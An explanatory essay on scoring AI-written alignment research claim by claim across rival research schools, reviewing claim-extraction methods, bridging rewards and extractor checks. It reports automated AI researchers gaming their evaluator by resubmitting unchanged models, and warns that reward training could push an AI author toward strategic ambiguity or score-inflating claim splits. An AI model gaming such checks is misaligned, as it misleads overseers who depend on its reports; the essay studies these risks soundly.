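# Scoring AI-written alignment research claim by claim across rival schools

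## What is claim-by-claim scoring, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Claim-by-claim scoring is a proposed method for grading research on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. A language model or a person splits a research text into short statements. Experts from rival alignment camps endorse or reject each statement separately, and a formula combines their votes into a single number. Developers could then use that number to train an AI system that writes alignment research.

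The procedure as a whole is a proposal, but researchers in other fields have tested its parts separately. Splitting text into claims comes from fact-checking, where a metric called FActScore grades generated text fact by fact. The method for counting votes from people who rarely agree comes from the crowd-sourced notes on the social network X.

An invented text shows why anyone would want such a thing:

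> "Fine-tuning cut deceptive answers on held-out prompts from 40% to 12%. This shows that the model became more honest. The method can therefore help align more capable systems."

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on selected examples, and held-out prompts are questions that the training did not include. The text makes three claims:

- **C1:** Fine-tuning cut deceptive answers on held-out prompts from 40% to 12%.
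- **C2:** The model became more honest.
- **C3:** The method can help to align more capable systems.

C1 reports a measurement, which a second team could check by rerunning the test. C2 interprets that measurement, and C3 extends it to systems the experiment did not include. Rerunning the test would not settle C2 or C3.

### Research that a benchmark can score

In some AI-written research, almost all the claims are like C1. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, as an "automated alignment researcher". The study, published in August, covers ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (caving to a user's false belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. All ten already have public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a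 scoring rule.

For each failure, five copies of the model worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and sent the result to a separate evaluator. The evaluator computed the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed. For example, a model that rises from 0.40 to 0.70 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1 has closed half the gap. The evaluator then took the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if it left the model's score on any one of them unchanged. A further check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

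Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in how its success is measured). The figure for deception was 82%. On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen.

The study's comparison with people needs more care, and Chen and colleagues themselves decline to call it direct. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the participants submitted once and could not revise after seeing a score, while the AI's figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which raises it. On three of the seven failures,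 no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero.

No expert had to judge whether a method was good. The version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, attributes this to an objective benchmark that replaces a fallible human. The paper version more modestly describes evaluations fixed in advance, which seems fairer because people chose the benchmarks and language models graded some of the answers. Even with these evaluations, the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

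An earlier experiment shows that a high score of this kind may not carry over to another model. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looking for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. On a scale where 1 is the best the strong model could do, two human researchers had reached 0.23 after a week, and the Claude copies reached 0.97. When the team applied the winning method to Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, they found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic suspects this reflects the limits of an early trial, which tried only one idea and used a simple scoring method. Even so, to conclude from the 0.97 that the method would help with more capable systems is to make claim C3, which the benchmark did not test. Anthropic adds that most alignment problems are less neat than this one.

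### Claims that no benchmark settles

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks have clear criteria and answers that experts reliably agree on, while fuzzy tasks lack such criteria and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as whether a picture contains a bus, but on others people make systematic errors. Deciding what an honesty test implies about a future system is one of the hard ones. Developers cannot put an advanced AI in a position to do serious harm just to see what it does, so they measure substitutes, such as answers to test prompts, and somebody has to judge how informative those substitutes are.

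Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He thinks much alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Other parts look more like philosophy or futurism, where evaluation comes down to "just thinking about it" and people have a much weaker record of reaching consensus.

Conceptual work has some benchmarks, and *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three of them. The main one is a collection of 287 positions with 763 critiques. According to *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), a human rater scored the critiques on qualities such as strength, clarity and correctness, so the answer key is itself expert judgement. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) reports that Oesterheld's scores on 209 critiques were fairly close to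 Cooper's, with an average loss of 0.139, where zero would mean identical scores. But the four people who rated a shared set of critiques all work at Redwood Research, a single AI safety organisation, so their agreement is weak evidence of how far researchers with different assumptions would agree.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten safety researchers to score AI-written research proposals. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, colleagues who had scored the same pair agreed 53% of the time, about what chance would give. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that researchers held with strong confidence after discussing them in pairs. Baig and colleagues used transcripts of those discussions to classify the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases, somebody had misread the proposal. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as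 how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. All ten researchers did empirical work, so a panel with a wider range of views would probably agree even less often.

### Three schools

Expert disagreement about C2 and C3 follows a pattern because researchers tend to belong to schools, groups that share assumptions about what the alignment problem is and what counts as progress on it. Researchers can be roughly divided into three schools.

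The *empirical school* expects to learn the most by finding and fixing failures in current models, then repeating this with each new generation. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* reflects this outlook in its call for concrete technical work that people can do today.

The *theory school* doubts that a model's current behaviour predicts how a far more capable model will behave, because nobody can safely run the decisive test. Before its members count a result as progress, they want an argument for why it should still hold for the more capable model.

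Members of the *interpretability school* want evidence from a model's internals, the numerical activity that produces its answers. They point out that two models can give the same honest-looking answer for different internal reasons.

These labels simplify, since many researchers hold parts of all three views. *Giving AIs safe motivations* centres on the theory school's worry, which it calls "generalization without room for mistakes", and lists both the study of behaviour and the study of internals as tools against it. Some people can also state the theory school's argument without accepting its usual conclusion. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* describes the argument that no one can safely try a technique on a superintelligence, but contends that safety research is not so different from research in other fields.

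Even if these descriptions of the schools are simplified, their members would probably vote differently on the invented text. All three could endorse C1 if the data are sound. An interpretability researcher might reject C2, since the model could have learned to avoid deception only on the kind of prompt used in the test. A theorist might accept C2 as a loose description but reject C3. An empirical researcher might endorse C2 and also accept C3, because "can help" is such a weak claim.

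### Reward, bridging and strategic ambiguity

In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that a model receives for each output. Training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. For mathematics or code, a program can often compute the reward by checking the answer. For claims like C2 and C3, somebody has to judge them, which takes a lot of work.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) shows how much expert grading this kind of work can require. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was trained to write plans for alignment experiments, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for the human expert. Training directly on the expert's scores worked well but used about 100,000 graded plans, more than any panel of human researchers will grade. Training on a cheaper grader's scores worked at first, but then the expert's opinion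 of the plans fell while the cheaper grader continued to rate them highly. The best remedy was to keep retraining the cheaper grader on the expert's written comments, which recovered the full improvement with a tenth of the expert's labour. This is encouraging for any scheme with few raters, though the experiment used a single AI expert and so did not test disagreement between rival schools.

With several schools, somebody must also decide whose approval counts. Suppose 70 of 100 raters belong to the empirical school and all 70 endorse C3, while the other 30 reject it. C3 passes a majority vote, but it gets little or nothing under a *bridging* rule, which credits what opposed groups both endorse. The best-known example is Community Notes, the system through which users of X attach corrections and context to posts. As Li, De and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community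 Notes with LLMs*, a note appears only when raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. They also propose using a predicted bridging score as the reward for AI systems that write notes. AI note writers already work on X, and R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* evaluates seven months of data on them.

A bridging reward on whole texts can favour *strategic ambiguity*, wording that lets each school take the text as support for its own view. Suppose the invented example had a vaguer ending: "These results are an encouraging step towards systems that deserve our trust." The empirical researcher thinks of the fall from 40% to 12% and approves. The theorist doesn't object, because calling the results a step doesn't imply that the goal has been reached. The interpretability researcher takes "deserve" to mean that someone will still have to look inside the systems. All three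 endorse the text without agreeing on anything. Training on the reward would encourage such sentences even if the model had no plan to be ambiguous.

Li and colleagues predict a similar problem. They warn that a system which simply maximises the bridging score would settle into a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. Their concern is more with tone than with double meaning, but the same pressure is behind both.

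Splitting the text into claims is meant to relieve that pressure. A verdict on a whole document lets a rater approve of the general drift and pass over the sentence that matters, and it doesn't show the author (or the training process) what earned the approval. *RLBFF*, a paper on training methods, similarly argues that human feedback usually lacks explicit criteria, which makes it hard to interpret and easy to exploit. A vote on C2 alone at least identifies what the rater has accepted. But splitting the text does not fix vague wording, and the "encouraging step" would be as hard to pin down in a list of claims as it was in the paragraph.

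### The procedure in five steps

1. **Extract.** An extractor, which may be a language model or a person, turns the text into atomic claims: short sentences, understandable on their own, that each state one thing a rater can endorse or reject. For the invented text these are C1, C2 and C3. The words "This shows that" and "therefore" have dropped out, and with them the assertion that C1 supports C2 and that C2 supports C3.

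2. **Check.** A second person or model compares the list with the original text, to see whether the extractor left anything out, added anything or changed the sense. This matters most when the extractor and the author are similar models, since they may share the same blind spots.

3. **Rate.** Researchers from each school endorse or reject every claim, without seeing how the others voted.

4. **Combine.** For each claim, a formula takes the endorsement share in each school, which is the fraction of its raters who said yes, and keeps the lowest. Say that 90% of empirical raters, 80% of theorists and 90% of interpretability researchers endorse C1. Its cross-school score is 80%. If the shares for C2 are 70%, 40% and 20%, it scores 20%. A second formula merges the scores of all the claims into one document score.

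5. **Reward.** The document score goes back to the AI author as its reward, either directly or through a cheaper grader that has learned to predict the raters' votes.

With those invented votes, the training signal would push the author away from C2 as it stands. The author could claim less, for instance that the model gave fewer deceptive answers on one kind of prompt, or run another experiment to supply what the interpretability school found missing. The designer of such a scheme should hope for the experiment, but narrowing the claim is much easier.

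Bowkis and colleagues raise a harder doubt about any method that breaks a difficult judgement into parts. Some of the parts will also be difficult to judge, and dividing the judgement helps only to the extent that each part is easier to judge than the whole. That seems likely for C1, which raters can now check without being swayed by the confident sentences after it. It is much less clear for C3, because the schools disagree about whether a method that worked on one model will help with a far more capable one, and scoring that claim separately doesn't make it easier to judge.

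## What counts as one claim, and how is a text split into claims?

Whether splitting a text helps depends on where it is split. Most of the evidence on this comes from automated fact-checking, where many systems build on FActScore. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the metric in *FACTSCORE* because a sentence is often too large a unit to call true or false. In their ChatGPT samples, a sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

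### How FActScore works

Min and colleagues chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, who came from several regions of the world and varied widely in fame. They asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers, for a biography of each person. A program split every biography into sentences, and InstructGPT broke each sentence into atomic facts, meaning short sentences that convey one piece of information. Human annotators then corrected the lists. A second group of annotators compared the facts with English Wikipedia and labelled each one supported, not supported or irrelevant. Two people labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on the system.

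For instance, a sentence about Ylona Garcia's television appearances became eight facts. Wikipedia supported four of them, such as "She has appeared in ASAP", but not the two that each placed her in another show. The last two facts stated only that those two productions were TV shows, and the annotators marked them irrelevant because they depended on the unsupported ones.

For a text with a list A of atomic facts and a knowledge source C, the score is the share of the facts that C supports:

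> f = (1/|A|) × Σ 1[C supports a], summed over every fact a in A

Here |A| is the number of facts, and 1[…] equals 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. The Garcia sentence scores 4/8, or 50%, because irrelevant facts count toward the total. A system's FActScore is the average of f over its biographies, excluding refusals. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. The measure doesn't penalize omissions, so a short, safe biography can outscore a fuller one.

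Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which language models split the text and check the facts. With the best checker for each system, its scores came within two percentage points of human scores. Its verdicts on single facts were less reliable, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. A training reward for research would need the single verdicts to be right as well, because they determine which claims the author learns to change.

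### Three assumptions that rival schools break

FActScore assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact has equal weight, and that the source does not conflict or overlap with itself. These assumptions hold reasonably well for biographies and Wikipedia, but not for the opinions of rival schools.

Even with biographies, two annotators sometimes labelled the same fact differently, and about 70% of these disagreements arose because the fact was open to interpretation. One was over whether Chadwick Boseman "was a producer", given that he had produced a single music video. Min and colleagues consider such cases rare in biographies, but they warn that FActScore does not apply where facts are nuanced, open-ended or debatable. That description fits C2 and C3, the claims that the model became more honest and that the method can help to align more capable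 systems. The proposed procedure replaces the yes-or-no test with the cross-school score, so C2 contributes 0.2 to the sum instead of 0 or 1. The sum then measures the schools' approval of the claims rather than factual support.

Equal weight is also hard to defend. A plain average gives C1 and C3 the same influence, though an empirical researcher may regard the measurement as the whole contribution and a theorist may care only about C3. Importance labels could help if they separated claims clearly. In *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Reddy and colleagues, 2023), annotators rated 419 of 678 claims from ChatGPT answers "most important", 227 "intermediate" and only 32 "less important". Labels that put 95% of claims in the top two classes would not change an average much. Baig and colleagues also found that researchers' disagreements often came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently,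 so a single set of weights would favour whichever school chose them.

A source can contradict itself. Wikipedia's pages, for example, disagree about whether Tim Fischer became Australia's ambassador to the Holy See in 2008 or 2009, which is a mistake an editor can correct. Schools conflict because they hold different, though overlapping, views, and a panel's designer wants to record that conflict. The designer could treat each school as its own source and compute three separate scores, or combine the schools claim by claim, as the cross-school score does.

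Splitters built for fact-checking often rely on the first assumption. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes an extractor called Claimify, which starts by removing whatever it classifies as unverifiable. From the invented text it might keep C1 and discard C2 and C3, the two claims that most need a panel. *VeriFact* (2025), a study of checking clinical text against patient records, uses a more suitable definition, in which an atomic claim is a single assertion with a subject, a predicate and an object, and may be a hypothesis. C3 would therefore be kept. The definition also requires atomic claims to be indivisible, which is much harder to apply.

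### Why splitting has no natural end

An extractor that splits text into atomic claims has no clear place to stop. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which divides easily into one claim about each state. But an extractor could also derive the claims that some state has such a ban, that California has banned something, and that California exists. Earlier studies had also found that finer splitting did not consistently improve fact-checking, so Metropolitansky and Larson left atomicity out of their criteria for a good extractor.

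Wang and colleagues also call the notion of a claim subjective. Their example is "Canada is a constitutional monarchy, and as such, it does not have a king", which a checker could treat as one claim or two. Splitting it separates the true half from the false half but loses the link that "as such" expresses.

People and models often disagree about how many claims a sentence contains. In Factcheck-Bench, ChatGPT and the human annotators counted differently for 66 of the 277 sentences with factual content. ChatGPT found more claims than the annotators in 48 of these sentences and fewer in 18. The FActScore annotators also tended to think the model had split the text too finely, since they merged facts in 34% of cases and split them further in 18%. In both projects, people edited a list that a model had drafted, so they would probably have differed from it more if they had started with the text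 alone.

### Splitting into properties and relations

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) drew on Bertrand Russell for a firmer rule. Russell held that the simplest facts consist of a thing having a property or of things standing in a relation. On this view, the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic" contains four claims: that Babbage was French, that he was a mathematician, that he was a philosopher, and that he was a food critic. If an extractor keeps "French mathematician" as one claim, a checker who knows that Babbage was English has to reject all of it, even though he was a mathematician.

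The second ingredient is neo-Davidsonian analysis, named after the philosopher Donald Davidson, which treats an event as a thing with properties and relations of its own. C1 then comes out roughly like this:

> There is an event e such that: e is a reduction; fine-tuning brought e about; e affected the rate of deceptive answers on held-out prompts; e began at 40%; and e ended at 12%.

Each part is a candidate claim. Wanner and colleagues split 21 sentences by hand to show a language model how to do this. Each prompt included eight of them, seven that were always the same and one chosen for its resemblance to the sentence being split. They decided not to count existence as a property, which would rule out "California exists" as a claim. In practice, the model split sentences much less finely than the theory required. Given a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death, this splitter and its rivals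 all kept the date or place attached, and none produced the bare claim that he had died.

The method suits biographies because nearly every claim in them is about a named person. C3 is about systems it doesn't name. Its logical form is roughly "there are systems x such that x is more capable than the tested model and the method can help to align x". Splitting it at the "and" gives two claims, "Some systems are more capable than the tested model" and "The method can help to align some systems". All three schools could endorse both and still reject C3, because the two claims could be true of different systems. In logical notation, ∃xP(x) ∧ ∃xQ(x) does not imply ∃x(P(x) ∧ Q(x)). An extractor for alignment research would have to keep such parts together, even if it split other text more finely.

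### How far the splitter moves the score

Wanner and colleagues then ran different splitters on the same texts, which were biographies of 500 people from each of 12 language models. They compared the splitters by DecompScore, a measure they introduced, which is the average number of subclaims per text that the original sentence supports. The table shows four of their splitters. WiCE is an earlier dataset of Wikipedia claims whose creators also used a splitting prompt, and PredPatt is a program that uses a sentence's grammar to find its claims.

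| Splitter | Supported subclaims per biography (DecompScore) | Average FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Russellian and neo-Davidsonian examples | 42.3 | 33.0% |
| FActScore's own prompt | 31.7 | 35.3% |
| PredPatt | 29.2 | 24.1% |
| WiCE's prompt | 20.0 | 33.0% |

The same biographies thus received average FActScores between 24.1% and 35.3%. Most of that range comes from PredPatt, which split sentences badly. The original sentences supported only 86% of its subclaims, and one subclaim was "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Without PredPatt, the averages range from 33.0% to 35.3%. The finest and coarsest splitters both gave an average of 33.0%, though the finest produced twice as many supported claims.

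Some models' scores varied more between splitters than the averages did. GPT-4 scored 51.1% with the finest splitter and 55.9% with FActScore's own. The order of two small models also changed. Alpaca 7B scored higher than Vicuna 7B with the finest splitter (35.0% to 32.4%) but slightly lower with WiCE's (33.7% to 34.0%).

None of this shows how finely a text should be split. DecompScore rises each time a sentence is split into more claims that it supports, so it favours fine splitting, and Wanner and colleagues concede that the ideal number of claims for a given text is difficult to determine. The examples in the prompt seemed to affect the splits more than the wording of the instruction did. Whoever builds an extractor for alignment research would therefore need to split some alignment texts by hand as examples, and these would largely determine how finely the extractor splits. That seems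 a good reason to involve all the schools in writing them.

Rankings may change less than scores when different models split and check the claims. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilt the metric with freely available models, using Olmo to split texts into claims and Gemma to check them. All ten language models it graded scored lower than before. GPT-4, for example, got 50.1%, compared with 73.1% and 59.9% from the two original automatic checkers. But the correlation with the original scores was above 0.99, and the order stayed the same, except that one of the original checkers had put ChatGPT slightly ahead of GPT-4.

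Mistakes in splitting may also matter little. *VetScore* (2026), a study of fact-checking for answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual check of 120 randomly chosen segments, which found a flawed split in 11. The most common flaw was a slight change of meaning. Correcting the flaws changed the combined scores by 0.07 on average in the affected segments, and by 0.006 on average over all 120. The corrections didn't make the whole list of claims finer or coarser, so this result doesn't contradict the differences that Wanner and colleagues found.

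Neither result is very reassuring for someone designing a reward. A ranking of models averages over hundreds of biographies, but a reward is given to one text at a time. If some kinds of sentence reliably split into more claims that everyone endorses, training could teach the AI author to write more sentences of that kind.

### The invented text at two levels

The three claims C1, C2 and C3 are a fairly coarse split, one claim per sentence. A finer split might look like this:

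| Coarse claim | Finer claims | Could a rater endorse one part and reject another? |
|---|---|---|
| **C1:** Fine-tuning cut deceptive answers on held-out prompts from 40% to 12%. | (a) Before fine-tuning, the model gave deceptive answers to 40% of the test prompts. (b) After fine-tuning, the figure was 12%. (c) The test prompts did not appear in the training data. (d) Fine-tuning caused the fall. | Yes for (c) and (d). Hardly for (a) and (b), since the same records settle both. |
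| **C2:** The model became more honest. | (a) The model's honesty changed. (b) The change was an increase. | Hardly. The dispute is about what counts as honesty, and it affects both parts. |
| **C3:** The method can help to align more capable systems. | (a) The method can help to align some systems. (b) Some systems are more capable than the tested model. | A rater could endorse both parts and still reject C3. |

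The most useful split separates (d) from the rest of C1. The verb "cut" implies a causal claim, and a rater might accept both percentages but suspect that any extra training would have had the same effect. Testing this would require training a second copy of the model on unrelated examples and comparing the results. If C1 stays whole, this rater must either reject a sound measurement or accept an untested causal claim.

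Finer splitting can also change the document score without changing a word of the text. Suppose the score is a plain average, as in FActScore. Keep the invented cross-school scores of 80% for C1 and 20% for C2, and give C3 20% as well:

- With three coarse claims, the text scores (80 + 20 + 20) / 3 = 40%.
- If the extractor divides C1 into four claims that each score 80%, the text scores (4 × 80 + 20 + 20) / 6 = 60%.
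- If it also divides C3 into two claims that each score 95%, the text scores (4 × 80 + 20 + 2 × 95) / 7, or about 76%.

The designer could prevent the first jump by averaging within each original sentence before averaging across sentences. C1 would then count once, however many pieces it was split into. This wouldn't prevent the second jump, because the claim the schools rejected is no longer on the list.

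### Choosing the level

If no level of detail suits every purpose, a designer could choose the level to suit whoever checks the claims. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) defines a claim's atomicity as log₂ of the number of facts it contains. A claim with one fact has atomicity 0 and a claim with four has 2, so a higher number means a coarser claim. Fragments such as "String exists", from a sentence about a poetry collection called *The String*, get −1. Several language models checked claims at six levels, and the level at which they were most confident differed between models. A Llama model with access to retrieved passages was most confident on single facts, while a smaller model trained specifically for the task was most confident on claims with four.

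In *dynamic decomposition*, a small network learns when to stop splitting claims. It decides whether to split each claim in two. If it splits one, the checking model checks the new claims, and the network's reward is the resulting change in that model's confidence. Confidence here is the gap between the probabilities the model gives to "true" and "false". The process repeats until the network splits no more claims.

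Lu and colleagues report average gains of 0.07 in confidence and 0.12 in accuracy, on scales from 0 to 1, but the accuracy gain comes from PerplexityAI's claims. They say that on ChatGPT's claims, which were harder to verify, confidence rose substantially while accuracy improved only negligibly. Their detailed results look worse for ChatGPT claims that held four facts, where accuracy fell below that of all four rival splitters. With retrieved passages, it was 65%, against at least 81% for the others. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a checking model that was too weak for the material.

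A panel of experts could go wrong in the same way. If its designers picked the level at which raters felt surest or the schools agreed most, they could end up with claims that are easy to vote on but leave out the dispute, such as the two halves of C3.

Work from 2026 has not settled on one level either. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a splitter trained to suit a particular checker. That splitter came first in three of six settings, and larger models with ordinary prompts or other existing methods came first in the rest. According to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting brings large gains when each subclaim has its own evidence and reliable labels, but can do harm without them. *CREDENCE* (2026) leaves the choice of splitter open and adds a step that evaluates and repairs the splitter's output.

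*The Warrant Gap* (2026) compares splitting a claim by six fixed questions (who, what, when, where, why and how) with splitting it into as many facts as it contains. The fixed questions broke short claims into fragments too vague to check, and the flexible split avoided this. The prompt for the flexible split also required every number, qualifier and modifier to appear in some fact, with nothing added. In the invented text, that rule would keep "held-out" in C1 and "can" in C3, and a rater's vote may depend on either word.

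Lu and colleagues tested only language models as checkers, so a trial would be needed to find how finely to split claims for human experts. A sensible trial might start with coarse claims and let raters mark any claim that they accept only in part. Min and colleagues avoided a "partial support" label because annotators may interpret it differently, but on a panel the mark could send the claim back for splitting instead of counting as a vote. The rater who doubts the cause would probably send back C1, and the extractor would separate the measurement from the causal claim. The 40% and the 12% would stay together unless a rater objected to only one of them. Each returned claim would need another round of votes, which would be a lot of work if raters returned many of them.

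## How can we check that the extracted claims say what the text says?

Raters who see only a list of claims vote on whatever the extractor wrote. If the extractor got the text wrong, the author is scored for something it never said. Metropolitansky and Larson, who built the extractor Claimify, propose three tests for such a list:

- *Entailment*: if the text is true, every extracted claim must be true too.
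- *Coverage*: together, the claims capture what the text asserts.
- *Decontextualization*: each claim makes sense on its own and keeps the meaning it had in the text.

An extraction can fail any one of these tests and pass the other two, as these examples from the invented text show.

| Test | Faulty extraction | The fault |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "The method will align more capable systems." | The author wrote only that it "can help". |
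| Coverage | A list with C1 and C3 but without C2 | The assertion about honesty is missing, though both remaining claims are accurate. |
| Decontextualization | "Fine-tuning cut deceptive answers from 40% to 12%." | Without "on held-out prompts", a rater may suspect that the test reused training questions. |

C1, C2 and C3 keep almost the exact wording of the text, so they pass the entailment test. They also cover everything the text asserts except the links between its sentences. They do less well on decontextualization, because C2 doesn't identify "the model" and C3 doesn't identify "the method", so a rater would need to read both alongside C1.

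### Context that would change a vote

People often disagree about how much context a claim needs. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith's support for government regulations clashed with the host's free-market views. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" seems complete, but a fact-checker might call it false after finding that Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare, even though this evidence doesn't contradict the original sentence. Other claims are clear even though they seem incomplete. For example, one mentions "the court" that halted the Florida recount and helped to secure Bush's presidency, which can only be the US Supreme Court.

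Metropolitansky and Larson therefore test whether the missing context changes a fact-checking system's verdict. A language model writes a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, which must still entail the shorter version. The system then searches for evidence on each version separately and gives each a verdict. With Google as the search engine, the two verdicts differed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and for between 11.9% and 13.0% of the claims from three other extractors, so the four were similar on this measure.

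On a panel, votes take the place of verdicts: context is missing if adding it would change a rater's vote. For C2, the two versions might be:

For example, the short version of a claim is "The model became more honest," and the full version is "The model became more honest after fine-tuning that cut its deceptive answers on held-out prompts from 40% to 12%."

An empirical researcher might reject the short version for lack of evidence but endorse the full one. The entailment condition is important here because "The model became more honest on held-out prompts" looks like C2 with added context but is a weaker claim that the author did not make. An interpretability researcher could endorse it and still reject C2.

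Showing each version to half of every school would be the cleanest way to run this test, but it needs a lot of raters. Suppose a school has 20 raters and about half of them endorse the claim. With ten raters per version, the difference between the two endorsement shares has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, so we could detect only a huge effect. We could use fewer raters by showing each one the short version, recording the vote, then showing the full version and counting the changed votes. Some raters might change their votes because they assume the new information is supposed to matter, but this method still seems good enough for spot-checking a sample of claims.

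A rater can misunderstand a claim without the vote changing. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of "Miller has been described as an architect", a claim taken from a sentence that calls Stephen Miller the architect of Trump's immigration policies. A search might find a building architect called John Miller and confirm the claim for the wrong reason. For 7.9% of Claimify's claims, the short and full versions were each supported by their own evidence, but the short version's evidence did not support the full version. A rater could likewise endorse C3 while thinking of a different method. Asking raters for a one-line reason would reveal some of these cases.

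### Accurate claims that leave much out

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other extractors, DnD, SAFE and VeriScore, on 396 Microsoft Copilot answers to questions on a wide range of topics. To measure coverage, they divided sentences into elements and labelled each one verifiable or unverifiable. In "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", the two numbers are verifiable and "iconic" is not. An extractor's coverage accuracy is the share of elements it handles correctly, by including verifiable ones and leaving out unverifiable ones.

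| Extractor | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable elements included | Coverage accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 87.9% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 76.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 74.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 64.7% |

Almost all of VeriScore's claims were accurate, but they left out 44% of the verifiable content. The entailment figure is a percentage of the extracted claims, so a missing claim cannot lower it. An extractor that returned only C1 from the invented text would score 100% on entailment and raise the document score to 80%, from the earlier average of 40%.

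The coverage figures don't apply directly to alignment research, because an extractor scores better on them by leaving out whatever nobody can verify. If C2 and C3 count as unverifiable, dropping them improves the score. A panel needs a stricter measure, the share of all the text's assertions that appear in the extracted claims.

The same language model, GPT-4o, ran and graded all four extractors, which could hide shared mistakes. When Metropolitansky and Larson checked samples by hand, they disagreed with GPT-4o's entailment verdict on 5 of 80 claims and accepted 97% of its coverage labels in 80 sentences. They disagreed with an older model, trained specifically to judge entailment, on 12 or 32 of the same 80 claims, depending on how they set it up.

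Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, goes further and uses automatic tests of this kind as a reward for training an extractor:

> R = α × completeness + β × correctness + γ × semantic entropy

Completeness is a checking model's estimate of the probability that the claims together capture the original text. Correctness is the share of claims that follow from the original text. For semantic entropy, the checking model groups claims that repeat one another. The entropy is −Σ P(G) log P(G), where P(G) is the share of claims in group G. Four distinct claims give log 4, or about 1.39, and four paraphrases of one claim give 0.

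All three terms are necessary. An extractor that returned the text unsplit would score very well on the first two and get zero for entropy. One that produced many unrelated claims would have high entropy but fail the other two. A small Llama model did roughly this. Its entropy was 2.62, nine times that of Huang's best extractor, but only 11% of its claims were correct.

Huang's best extractor reached 99.0% correctness and 93.7% completeness. The reward training contributed very little to this, since the extractor had practically identical figures before it. The training mainly raised the extractor's entropy from 0.25 to 0.28.

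The checking model may also be unreliable on research texts. Huang trained it on summaries of 180 Wikipedia topics, and made the faulty examples by dropping whole claims from a list or by pairing a text with claims from elsewhere. A model can learn to detect such errors without learning to detect a missing "may". Huang's model was right 99.1% of the time on test data made in the same way, but only 72.0% on MultiNLI, a general entailment dataset, where an off-the-shelf model scored 94.0%.

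### Hedges, scope and conditions

An extractor that drops "may" or "in this sample" from a research text can turn a careful statement into a false one. Extractors seem to do fairly well on scientific prose when people check their output, although the checks differ in which errors they would catch.

*Drift Inspector* (Karimov, Ostarkov et al., 2026) used a language model to extract claims about each paper's contribution from abstracts at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Three of its authors rated 136 of these claims, mixed with 44 deliberately bad ones they did not know about. A good claim had to state a single contribution, stand on its own and be faithful to the abstract. The three raters judged 97.8%, 91.8% and 90.5% of the extracted claims good, and by majority vote they rejected all 44 bad ones. The most common faults in the extracted claims were details that the abstract did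 not support and background mistaken for a contribution.

These ratings don't measure omissions, and the extractor is instructed to omit background, motivation and raw performance figures. So from the invented text it might drop C1, the claim Claimify would be most likely to keep.

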